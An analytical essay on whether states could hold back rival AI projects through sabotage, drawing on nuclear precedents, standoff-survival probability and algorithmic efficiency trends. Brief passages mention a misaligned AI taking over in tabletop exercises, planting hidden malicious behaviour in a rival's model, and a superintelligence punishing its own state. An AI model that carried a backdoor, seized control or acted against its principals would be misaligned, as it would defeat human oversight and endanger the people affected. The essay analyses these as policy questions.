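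Sabotage is hard to sustain because the target learns. Developers fix the weakness an attacker used, keep more backups and watch their staff more carefully, so *d* would tend to fall over time unless attackers found new methods just as quickly. Barnett and Scher also worry about the early years, because governments are slow and might not develop good methods of sabotage in time. However, they think that if dangerous systems turn out to need large training runs, those runs would be fairly easy to sabotage.

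### What happens when projects harden

Governments that expect repeated attacks are likely to harden their projects. They could put data centres underground, spread training over many sites, or improve their cybersecurity. Mueller points out that a state bears most of the burden of these measures in advance, partly as slower AI progress. Protecting only some of a project may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains weak.

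Damaging an AI industry is much easier than stopping it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, counts hundreds of AI-related targets in each country and argues that neither country could hit all the targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still very centralized and fairly easy to destroy. They may be thinking of different targets. An attacker might need to hit only a few sites to interrupt a company's largest training run, but many more to prevent the company from continuing elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers can move training to other facilities and rebuild what they have lost.

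The RAND researchers would rather have states protect their AI from attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that both hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that attacks are less likely to succeed. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want to make the American AI industry more resilient.

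Such a plan might make war less likely, but it would sacrifice most of the delay that MAIM offers. If neither side could disrupt the other, both could develop AI as fast as they liked. Mazarr is less troubled by this because he expects superintelligence to emerge in many small and uneven steps, without a moment when one state could suddenly dominate. The choice between hardening and staying vulnerable therefore depends partly on how fast AI is likely to advance. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly, and fears losing control of it, would worry that neither side could slow down a well-defended project on the other side.

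Partial hardening may be the most dangerous outcome because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, it could leave rivals with only missiles to threaten. Rivals would then have no milder form of sabotage to use as a warning before anyone fired a missile. To avoid this, supporters of MAIM could ask governments to leave themselves open to milder sabotage. Delaney suggests that they would want governments to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity and to build data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. A government would probably struggle to defend such a policy after a rival had stolen or damaged its best AI.

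### Iraq and Syria

Mueller notes that nearly every way of attacking an AI project resembles an attack that states have carried out or considered against nuclear programmes.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. France never replaced it. If the aim was to stop Iraq from making plutonium in that reactor, the raid succeeded.

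The raid had a very different effect on Iraq's wider ambitions. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found from new Iraqi sources that Iraq had no real nuclear weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid led it to start one in secret. Iraq also had to enrich uranium, which was harder and slower than producing plutonium. The new programme was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

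A single figure for the delay makes little sense, because the raid closed one route and also gave Iraq a reason to pursue another. Without the raid, Saddam Hussein might have had a working reactor when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, as its defenders can fairly say, but he also might not have ordered a large secret programme in the 1980s.

Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear programme. Bombing alone would probably not have done so, because the attackers did not know where most of the programme was. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American planners began the war with two nuclear targets on their list, and inspectors later found more than twenty sites. A state that has suffered one attack has good reason to hide its next project, so a second attack needs better intelligence than the first.

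Syria is the best example of an attack that worked. On 6 September 2007, Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar. American intelligence officials said the following year that it had housed a nearly complete reactor, built with North Korean help. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, concluded in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and put up another building. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build a replacement reactor, so the delay has lasted almost two decades.

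Syria was unusually easy to stop. Its known effort depended on one reactor and a foreign supplier, and civil war broke out in 2011, before the programme had much time to recover. Israel also did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government drop the matter without public humiliation. Covert sabotage of an AI project might offer the same advantage, since the targeted government could blame an accident and quietly change course.

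In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear facilities, in wartime as well as peacetime. They found that attacks can delay a nuclear programme, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Iraq and Syria suggest some of those conditions. Both lost a reactor they could not easily replace by themselves, but Iraq recovered because it found a different route to a weapon and had the money, people and time to follow it.

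### Stuxnet

The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for a cyberattack on AI hardware. It attacked the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it changed the speed of the centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. Iran took about a thousand damaged centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Abecassis estimates that the worm damaged about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

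The New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials privately estimated that Stuxnet had set Iran's nuclear programme back by eighteen months to two years. Outside analysts were more sceptical. Iran replaced the centrifuges within months, and its output of enriched uranium grew during 2010. By 2015 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as when Stuxnet struck. The growth ended when Iran accepted limits under an international agreement.

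Stuxnet worked for a while because the operators did not know they were under attack. Once security researchers found the worm and publicised it in 2010, Iran could remove it and protect its machines against similar attacks. A state that plans to hold back a rival's AI for a decade would need a supply of such weapons, each of which might work only once.

Iran had also begun building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Covert sabotage might still have reached it, but an ordinary air raid could not. In June 2025 the United States attacked it with some of the heaviest conventional bombs in existence. This resembles what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear for AI, that hardening a target leads the attacker to use greater force, though Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

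### Iran since June 2025

The strikes of June 2025 did far more physical damage than Stuxnet. Israel and later the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, judged that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The institute saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

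Estimates of the delay varied widely. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put it at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July 2025 it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. The estimates differed partly because they measured different things. A country can restart a few centrifuges long before it can restore a whole industry, and a country that already has highly enriched uranium may need only a few.

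Shafaq News, citing Reuters and a confidential IAEA report of June 2026, puts Iran's unaccounted-for stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kilograms. That would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran had spent years making this material, and the strikes did not necessarily destroy it. The IAEA has watched by satellite as vehicles came and went at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its enriched uranium.

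Iran may also have an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

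Iran responded to the strikes by shutting inspectors out of the bombed sites. In February 2026 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). A second war began on 28 February, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that attackers hit nuclear facilities again. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, says one aim was to keep Iran from using its highly enriched uranium, and describes Iran as facing a choice between limiting its nuclear ambitions and restarting work on a weapon.

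The second war came only eight months after the first had ended. The attackers did not trust the delay to last, whatever its true length. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* noted that, three months into the new war, the IAEA's reports differed very little from those it had issued just before the fighting. The new strikes may still have achieved something, since inspectors could not visit the sites and would have missed much of the damage, but nobody outside Iran could confirm that the danger had shrunk.

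Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in November that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Iran's known enrichment plants are in ruins, so its capacity to enrich on a large scale has almost certainly fallen. But outsiders are less able to say what it could do with a small secret plant and the material it already had.

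Iran's case gives some reason to doubt that MAIM will lead to inspections. Inspectors had more access in Iran before the bombing than after it, and the government cited the threat of further attacks as a reason to keep them out. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that MAIM is meant to work mostly through threats, with attacks kept small and rare, and that Iran might still accept inspections in a settlement. But they offered America's campaign to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme as the analogy for MAIM, and events since then suggest that carrying out the threat can end the visibility into a rival's programme that a stable standoff needs.

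### What carries over to AI

Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres were a small test of what sabotage can do. At the start of March 2026, drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Amazon advised customers to use its facilities in other regions (Oman Observer, *Amazon cloud unit flags issues at Bahrain, UAE data centers*, 2026). After further attacks, it expected repairs to take months (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). The buildings stayed out of full use, but customers with copies of their data could carry on elsewhere.

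A superintelligence project would be harder to move than an ordinary company's website, because it might already be using most of the suitable chips its owners could get. But its software would survive, because developers can copy a trained model to any number of places. An attacker that destroyed a data centre would have to assume that a copy existed elsewhere. Model weights, like Iran's enriched uranium, hold years of work in a form that is easy to hide, and they are even harder to eliminate because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

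Knowledge also survives sabotage, as it did in Iraq. Killing scientists did not erase what Iran had learned about enrichment, and many more people understand how to train large AI models. If AI systems come to do most AI research, much of the expertise will be in their weights, and every surviving copy will preserve it. Killing researchers and stealing documents would then achieve even less than they did against nuclear programmes. Using that knowledge may also take less hardware over time, which would make each recovery easier.

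The strongest argument that sabotage can have lasting effects is that some inputs are hard to replace. Iraq and Syria could not easily replace a foreign-built reactor, while Iran could make its own centrifuges. AI is closer to the reactors for now, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the equipment that produces them. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply for months or years. Attacking a chip factory might therefore cause a much longer delay than attacking a data centre, but it would also hurt uninvolved countries and perhaps the attacker. Abecassis favours moving the red line back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. States would find such a line easier to monitor and enforce, but they would give up some of the benefits of more advanced AI.

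Software can also be sabotaged in a way that would have been less useful against a reactor. Delaney suggests that China might insert hidden malicious behaviour into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. If American officials could not rule it out, they might hesitate to use the model for military planning or to let it design its successor. A false claim would take almost no effort to make and could lead to months of checking. It would stop working once developers could reliably inspect what a model had learned, or if a government decided that falling behind was the greater risk.

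States could attack an AI project repeatedly, as they could Iran's nuclear programme, but they may not always be able to. Israel and the United States could misjudge Iran's progress and still attack again later. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking at all. An AI project that survived one attack might therefore reach superintelligence and prevent the next, so the attackers would need to time every attack correctly.

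Sabotaging an American or Chinese AI programme would be much more dangerous than past attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran. Those countries had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, whereas the United States and China both have them. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A government could use quiet methods that would probably not provoke war, but Mueller warns that attacks small enough to conceal may also have limited effects. A rival trying to hold back a nuclear power's AI programme for many years would have to keep finding attacks that did enough damage to matter but not enough to start a war.

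## How long can a standoff last if it can fail in any year?

A state that wants to hold back a rival's AI for decades has to succeed every year, because a single failure may end the standoff. Even a small yearly chance of failure therefore adds up. We can use simple probability to work out how quickly, and what conditions would let a standoff last indefinitely.

### A constant risk of breakdown

Imagine a thousand standoffs, all with the same breakdown rate *r*. If *r* is 10% a year, about a tenth of them fail in the first year, then about a tenth of the remainder in the second, and so on. Since failure can come at any moment, the share that lasts *T* years is

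e^(−*rT*),

where e is about 2.718.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development under mutual inspection until about 2040. The project's forecasters estimate about a 50% chance that such a slowdown would collapse or seriously weaken within ten years. If the risk were constant, the breakdown rate would be about 6.9% a year, and 25% of such arrangements would last twenty years and 12.5% would last thirty. An arrangement that had survived its first decade would have the same 50% chance of surviving the next as a new one.

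The 50% figure is a judgement about a negotiated deal, not a bare standoff. A bare standoff might fail sooner, because governments could not send inspectors to check an alarming report before acting on it. But no government could end it just by withdrawing from a treaty, so it might outlast a deal. The estimate also counts deals that only weaken, which is much less serious than a return to racing.

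Past treaties offer a rough check. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) notes that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty lasted thirty years, and the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles lasted thirty-one. START ran its full fifteen-year term, and New START lasted twelve years before Russia suspended it. Four of these five agreements broke down over a combined total of about ninety years, a rate of between 4% and 5% a year. The sample is tiny and leaves out agreements that still stand, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it may exaggerate how often treaties fail.

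It also ignores cheating. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty. The treaty survived, and the violation, an illegal radar, did not change the nuclear balance very much. But a single hidden AI project might decide who dominates the world, so an AI agreement could fail while everyone else still believed it was working.

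One of Plan A's authors estimates a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal in the first ten years, or comes close enough to force the other side to act. If this risk were independent of the 50% chance of breakdown, only 40% of deals would avoid both, and the combined rate would be about 9.2% a year. The two risks probably overlap, since discovering a covert project is one way a deal could break down.

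These estimates affect what people recommend. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, was asked what might change his mind about Plan A. He said that if he became convinced deals could stay stable for decades, that would be a strong argument for something much closer to a complete shutdown of AI development.

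### Will an exit come first?

If the standoff is a bridge, it only has to last until states find an exit, such as a verified agreement. Suppose an exit arrives at a rate *m*, just as a breakdown arrives at a rate *r*. At any moment, the chances of the two are in the ratio *m* to *r*, so the chance that the exit comes first is

*m* / (*m* + *r*).

If *m* is 10% a year and *r* is 6.9%, the bridge succeeds 59% of the time. Doubling *m* or halving *r* would raise this to 74%. A government that cannot make the standoff safer can therefore still improve its odds by working faster on inspection methods.

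The formula overstates the standoff's chance of success because it assumes an exit is possible from the first day. Inspectors need equipment, and governments need time to negotiate. If no exit were possible for the first five years, the chance of success would fall from 59% to about 42%, because the standoff would have to survive those years first. Preparing inspection methods before a standoff begins could avoid much of that loss.

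### What if the risk changes?

If the failure rate changes over time instead of staying constant, we can add up the rates from every year to get a total, *H*, and the chance that the standoff lasts through all those years is e^(−*H*).

If the yearly failure rate starts at 6.9% and falls by a tenth each year, the rates add up to only about 0.69 over all future years. The standoff then has about an even chance of lasting forever, and most of the danger comes in the first two decades.

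Suppose the rate starts at the same level but grows continuously at 20% a year. By the tenth year the rate has passed 50%, and only about 11% of standoffs have survived. Almost none would reach twenty years.

A durable end state therefore needs the sum of its yearly risks over all future years to stay finite. This is the same requirement as Ord's existential security, applied to an agreement or a standoff instead of to humanity. A falling rate is not enough if it falls too slowly. If the rate began at 6.9% a year, halved after ten years and then kept falling roughly in inverse proportion to the standoff's age, about 19% of standoffs would last a century and 4% would last a thousand years, but all would eventually fail.

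The annual failure rate can also appear to fall when nothing has improved. Suppose half of all standoffs have a rate of 1% and half have a rate of 20%, and nobody can tell which kind they are in. About 52% would last ten years, close to the AI Futures Project's figure. But 37% would last thirty years, three times as many as under a constant 6.9% rate, because nearly all the high-rate standoffs would have failed early. A standoff that had lasted ten years would have an 87% chance of being the 1% kind. This is a good reason not to extend a ten-year estimate to thirty years with much confidence.

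### Which way would the rate move?

The United States and the Soviet Union slowly learned to manage their nuclear rivalry. Ashikas IB (2026) traces Cold War arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which convinced both countries that they needed rules. They set up a hotline the following year, but PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia* dates the first treaty limiting their missiles, bombers and submarines to May 1972. Later treaties gave each side regular information about the other's forces, so it had less need to plan for the worst. An AI standoff might become safer in the same way. But if it began with a 6.9% chance of breaking down each year, it would have only an even chance of lasting a decade, which is how long the first treaty took after the missile crisis.

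Regulators could learn too. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if Plan A failed, the most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake. He worries most about the early years, before regulators and scientists have gained experience.

Regular contact between governments can stop a dispute from getting worse, and Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* calls such channels essential. But they do little good if the two sides want to discuss different things. At the first US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, and the meeting made no meaningful progress.

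Changes of leadership have the opposite effect. The United States left the Iran deal after a new president took office. In about ten of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, players began with an informal US-China agreement to pursue something like Plan A. In roughly two, the countries restricted computing power for a few years without making much progress on alignment, and then a new administration abandoned the limits and raced to superintelligence. The AI was misaligned and took over. Ten games are too few to estimate a rate, but the problem is realistic, because any American commitment that lasts ten years must survive at least two presidential elections. If each election had a one-in-five chance of producing a government that ended the arrangement, its chance of survival would be 64% after two elections and 51% after three, even if nothing else could go wrong. Much of the risk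 would be concentrated around elections, so we could infer little about it from the calm years in between.

Arms control also depends on the political mood. CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* calls it "a product of its time" and notes that New START followed a deliberate attempt to improve relations with Russia in 2009. The mood had changed by 2023, when Russia stopped complying with the treaty's inspections and notifications. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026), the Russian government argued that arms control could not be separated from the war in Ukraine. A war over Taiwan could similarly disrupt compliance with an AI agreement. Kokotajlo imagines that the two sides would stop sharing information as a side effect of the fighting, then begin to suspect each other of racing, and then race.

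A long calm might itself weaken the standoff. People who had never seen a dangerous AI project might doubt that one was possible, and a government would find it harder to justify holding back. Messmer (2026) describes an opposite pressure, with growing nuclear risks and the expense of an arms race potentially making arms control attractive again. The breakdown rate might therefore rise and fall in cycles. This would not help the standoff last, because its chance of surviving depends on the average rate. If the rate spent half its time at 2% a year and half at 12%, a standoff would have the same 25% chance of lasting twenty years as at a constant 7%.

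Learning could bring the yearly failure rate down a long way, but probably not to zero. Elections and unrelated wars do not become rarer just because a standoff has lasted a long time. If they kept the rate from ever falling below 1% a year, the chance of the standoff lasting a century would be 37% at best. This estimate leaves out cheaper computing and better algorithms, which would weaken the threat of sabotage over time.

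### What can nuclear deterrence tell us?

Nuclear deterrence is the closest thing to a long-running standoff, and researchers have tried to estimate its breakdown rate in several ways.

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman estimated the yearly risk that a crisis like the one over Cuba would lead to full-scale war. He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and one of the three did. He then guessed that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading someone to use a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying the four numbers gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. This covers only one route to war, and in 2021 Hellman put the total risk at about 1% a year.

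In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) combined the frequency of false alarms with the chance that leaders would mistake one for a real attack and launch their own missiles. Their estimates of the annual risk ranged from a few hundredths of a percent to several percent. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how leaders would behave in the few minutes they would have to decide.

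Other researchers ask experts. In a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, the average answer was a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, including attacks by terrorists. No such attack occurred in that time. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events.

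The table shows these as yearly rates and adds the AI Futures Project's estimate for comparison. The last column gives the chance of eighty years without a failure if the rate stayed constant.

| Estimate | What counts as failure | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack | 3.4% | 6% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 98% to 67% |
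| Hellman, 2021 | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | 45% |
| Experts, 2024 | More than ten million deaths | 0.24% | 82% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | More than ten million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |
| AI Futures Project | Breakdown or decline of an AI slowdown | 6.9% | 0.4% |

The world has gone about eighty years without a nuclear war. This record makes a constant annual risk of nuclear war above 4% look unlikely, but it does little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Eighty years without a war would happen 45% of the time at 1% and 92% of the time at 0.1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about a factor of two. The difference between the two risks matters a great deal over several centuries. The record may also be biased, since fewer people would be around to study it if a nuclear war had happened.

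Near misses might add to the evidence, but people disagree about what they show. President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war over Cuba was between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later judged it to have been small. In their debate *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the political scientist Scott Sagan treated close calls as signs that military organizations are prone to accidents, while Kenneth Waltz thought that fear of nuclear weapons makes governments careful when it matters. The same incident can support either view, since something went wrong and war did not follow. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security is closer to Sagan's view. It attributes the world's survival of the early Cold War partly to "a great degree of luck".

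Nuclear deterrence can tolerate a good deal of cheating, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states have to catch every serious attempt at AI dominance in time to stop it. Even the lowest estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war therefore would not show that an AI standoff could last as long. Supporters who cite the long nuclear peace need a reason to think that states can detect AI projects reliably enough to make up for this difference.

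### Why states might act before the balance shifts

Some breakdowns are accidents, but a government could also decide that ending the standoff now is better than waiting. The political scientist James Fearon explained how this can be rational in his paper *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should usually be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. The bargain can still fail if one side expects to become stronger, because it cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

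Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100, of which 10 is available this year and 90 afterwards. If they fought today, B would have a 60% chance of winning everything and each side would lose 10 in the fighting, so B can expect 50 from a war. But B knows that A is growing stronger and that B's chance of winning will fall to 20% by next year.

A can offer B all of this year's 10, but next year A could expect 62 from a war, so it would never leave B more than 28 of the remaining 90. B would get at most 38 by waiting, so it attacks. Both would do better if A could guarantee B 55, since A would keep 45 instead of the 30 it can expect from war. But by next year A would have no reason to keep that promise.

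Whether B attacks depends on the size and speed of the shift. If B's chance of winning slipped only from 60% to 57%, A could compensate B with this year's 10, and B would have no reason to attack. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too far and too fast for the rising state to compensate the declining one in time.

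Intelligence recursion could cause a larger and faster shift in power than any that Fearon or Powell had in mind. A state that expected its rival to start a recursion soon, or to protect its data centres so well that sabotage would no longer work, would have reason to strike while it still could. A leading state could also have reason to break out of an agreement early if the agreement let its rivals catch up, because its best chance of reaching superintelligence alone would be at the start.

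Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of losing control of AI does not settle these disputes over relative power. Letting Chinese companies catch up might persuade China to accept a deal but could make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back. Even if the two governments agreed on a division that satisfied both today, one might regret it as the balance changed.

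Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro offer some hope in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, power shifts when a state chooses to invest in becoming stronger, for example by starting a nuclear weapons programme. If its rival would see the investment and attack to stop it, there is no point in investing, and peace holds. War comes when the rival cannot tell what the state is doing. It may then attack a state that has invested nothing, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

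In a standoff like the one MAIM describes, the breakdown rate seems to depend heavily on how good each side's intelligence is about the other's AI projects. If intelligence agencies found twenty ambiguous signs of a secret project each year, and each had a 0.2% chance of provoking a mistaken attack, those errors alone would produce a breakdown rate of about 4% a year. Governments could demand stronger evidence before attacking, but they would be more likely to miss a real project. Only better inspection can reduce both kinds of error at once.

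In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, a rival will not go to war over an investment that would harm it less than the war would. A state could therefore advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Delaney has a similar fear about the gradual automation of AI research.

Inspection also stops helping if a dangerous project becomes too small to find. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's proposal asked what would keep a deal stable if both governments could run superintelligence with so few resources that each could do it in secret. Each might hold back for fear that its own AI would be misaligned, but it would have to be worried enough to refuse even though the other might be going ahead. That takes much more conviction than signing a deal that inspectors can enforce.

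States could try to make defection less rewarding. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, thinks any treaty will be vulnerable because a state that broke it and built an aligned superintelligence would gain so much. He proposes a widely endorsed norm that a future superintelligence should take more from treaty-breakers than they gained by cheating. A state planning to cheat would then have to worry that its own AI would punish it. This could work only if the AI did not simply obey the state, and a government confident enough to break a treaty might also be confident that it could control its AI. Manheim admits that an obedient superintelligence is possible, though he thinks building one would be disastrous for its makers. He claims only that the norm would shift incentives slightly.

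Slower AI progress might do more to reduce the motive to act early. If a year's lead brought only a modest advantage, a government could tolerate a rival's temporary lead and negotiate over it. By preventing intelligence recursion, a standoff removes the largest shift in power that its members have to fear, which makes the standoff easier to maintain. But once a government believes that the threat of sabotage will soon stop working, it has a reason to act before then.

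## How fast do cheaper chips and better algorithms weaken the threat?

A state can sabotage only the AI projects it can find and reach. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, because states that controlled uranium could limit who else built a bomb. The comparison holds while dangerous AI needs so many chips that projects are few and large. Satellites can photograph a large project's power lines and cooling equipment, and its owner cannot move it quickly. If there are only a few projects, an intelligence agency can watch them all and a cyber command can prepare an attack on each. As developers learn to reach the same capability with less hardware, more groups can afford a project and each project is harder to see.

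The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first publicly known model to take more than 10^26 operations to train was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. (An operation is a single addition or multiplication.) If past growth continued, about 30 models would have passed that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of sites to watch need not grow as fast, because the same few companies would presumably build many of these models.

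### Cheaper computing, and less of it

Chipmakers sell more computing per dollar every year, and researchers find methods that need less computing to reach a given capability. These gains multiply, so if computing per dollar doubles while the computing needed falls to a tenth, the cost of that capability falls to a twentieth.

Better algorithms are a greater problem than cheaper chips for a state that relies on sabotage. Cheaper chips still come from a few factories and have to be shipped, so the state can trace them. Anyone who learns a better algorithm can use it on chips they already own, with no production or shipment to trace.

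Hardware improves fairly slowly. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu compared 470 graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Computing speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the processors AI researchers typically used, a gain of 30% to 40% a year. Their data end before the AI boom, and chip shortages since then may have kept some buyers from getting the full benefit.

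Algorithmic progress is faster and much harder to measure. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how a model's size, training data and date affect how well it predicts text. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The plausible range for the halving time was wide, from five to fourteen months.

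Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a different method to estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year. An AI's "time horizon" is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled every seven months. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but used different amounts of compute. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon a little under three times as long. At that rate, compute would have had to grow about fourteenfold a year to explain the trend by itself. It grew about fourfold, and better algorithms can account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

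In December 2025 Ho and a different group of colleagues published a higher figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. To compare them, the researchers built a statistical model that puts the ability of each AI and the difficulty of each test on one scale.

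The estimates differ partly because they cover different gains. Those based on text prediction cover only pretraining, the first stage of training. They leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developers reward success, though this has produced much of the recent progress. Benchmark scores include those gains, but also any that come from preparing models for the tests. Analysts who track the cost of matching one old score with a new model sometimes find that it falls more than tenfold a year, and such preparation probably explains some of the difference. The relevant measure for a standoff is the cost of reproducing a capability that someone has already reached, so the sixfold figure seems more useful than the threefold one, though neither is precise.

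### How small could a large project become?

Consider a training run of 10^26 operations on the H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023. It can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they reach 40% of that. In three months, each chip would complete about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, and the run would need

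10^26 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site would use about 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion.

If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the same capability would take one thirty-sixth of the compute after two years. The run would need about 900 chips and little more than one megawatt. If chip prices also halved over those two years, the hardware would cost about $13 million. If algorithms become only three times more efficient each year, the run would need about 3,550 chips and five megawatts. Either project would look much like an ordinary company's data centre.

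This calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate, that the project learns of every improvement, and that each improvement works as well in a small run as in a large one. It also leaves out the experiments that precede the final run. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so 10^26 operations is only a convenient starting point.

The same arithmetic shows how long a margin of safety would last. Suppose the smallest dangerous project needs *M* times as many chips as the smallest project that rivals can reliably find, and the number it needs falls by a factor of *g* each year. The margin disappears after

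ln *M* / ln *g* years.

A hundredfold margin would last 2.6 years if progress is sixfold a year and 4.2 years if it is threefold. Better intelligence gathering would not extend it by much, since an agency that learned to spot projects a tenth as large would gain 1.3 years at the faster rate and 2.1 at the slower.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026

The worked example starts close to current industry practice. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to the Chinese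 technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he also thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

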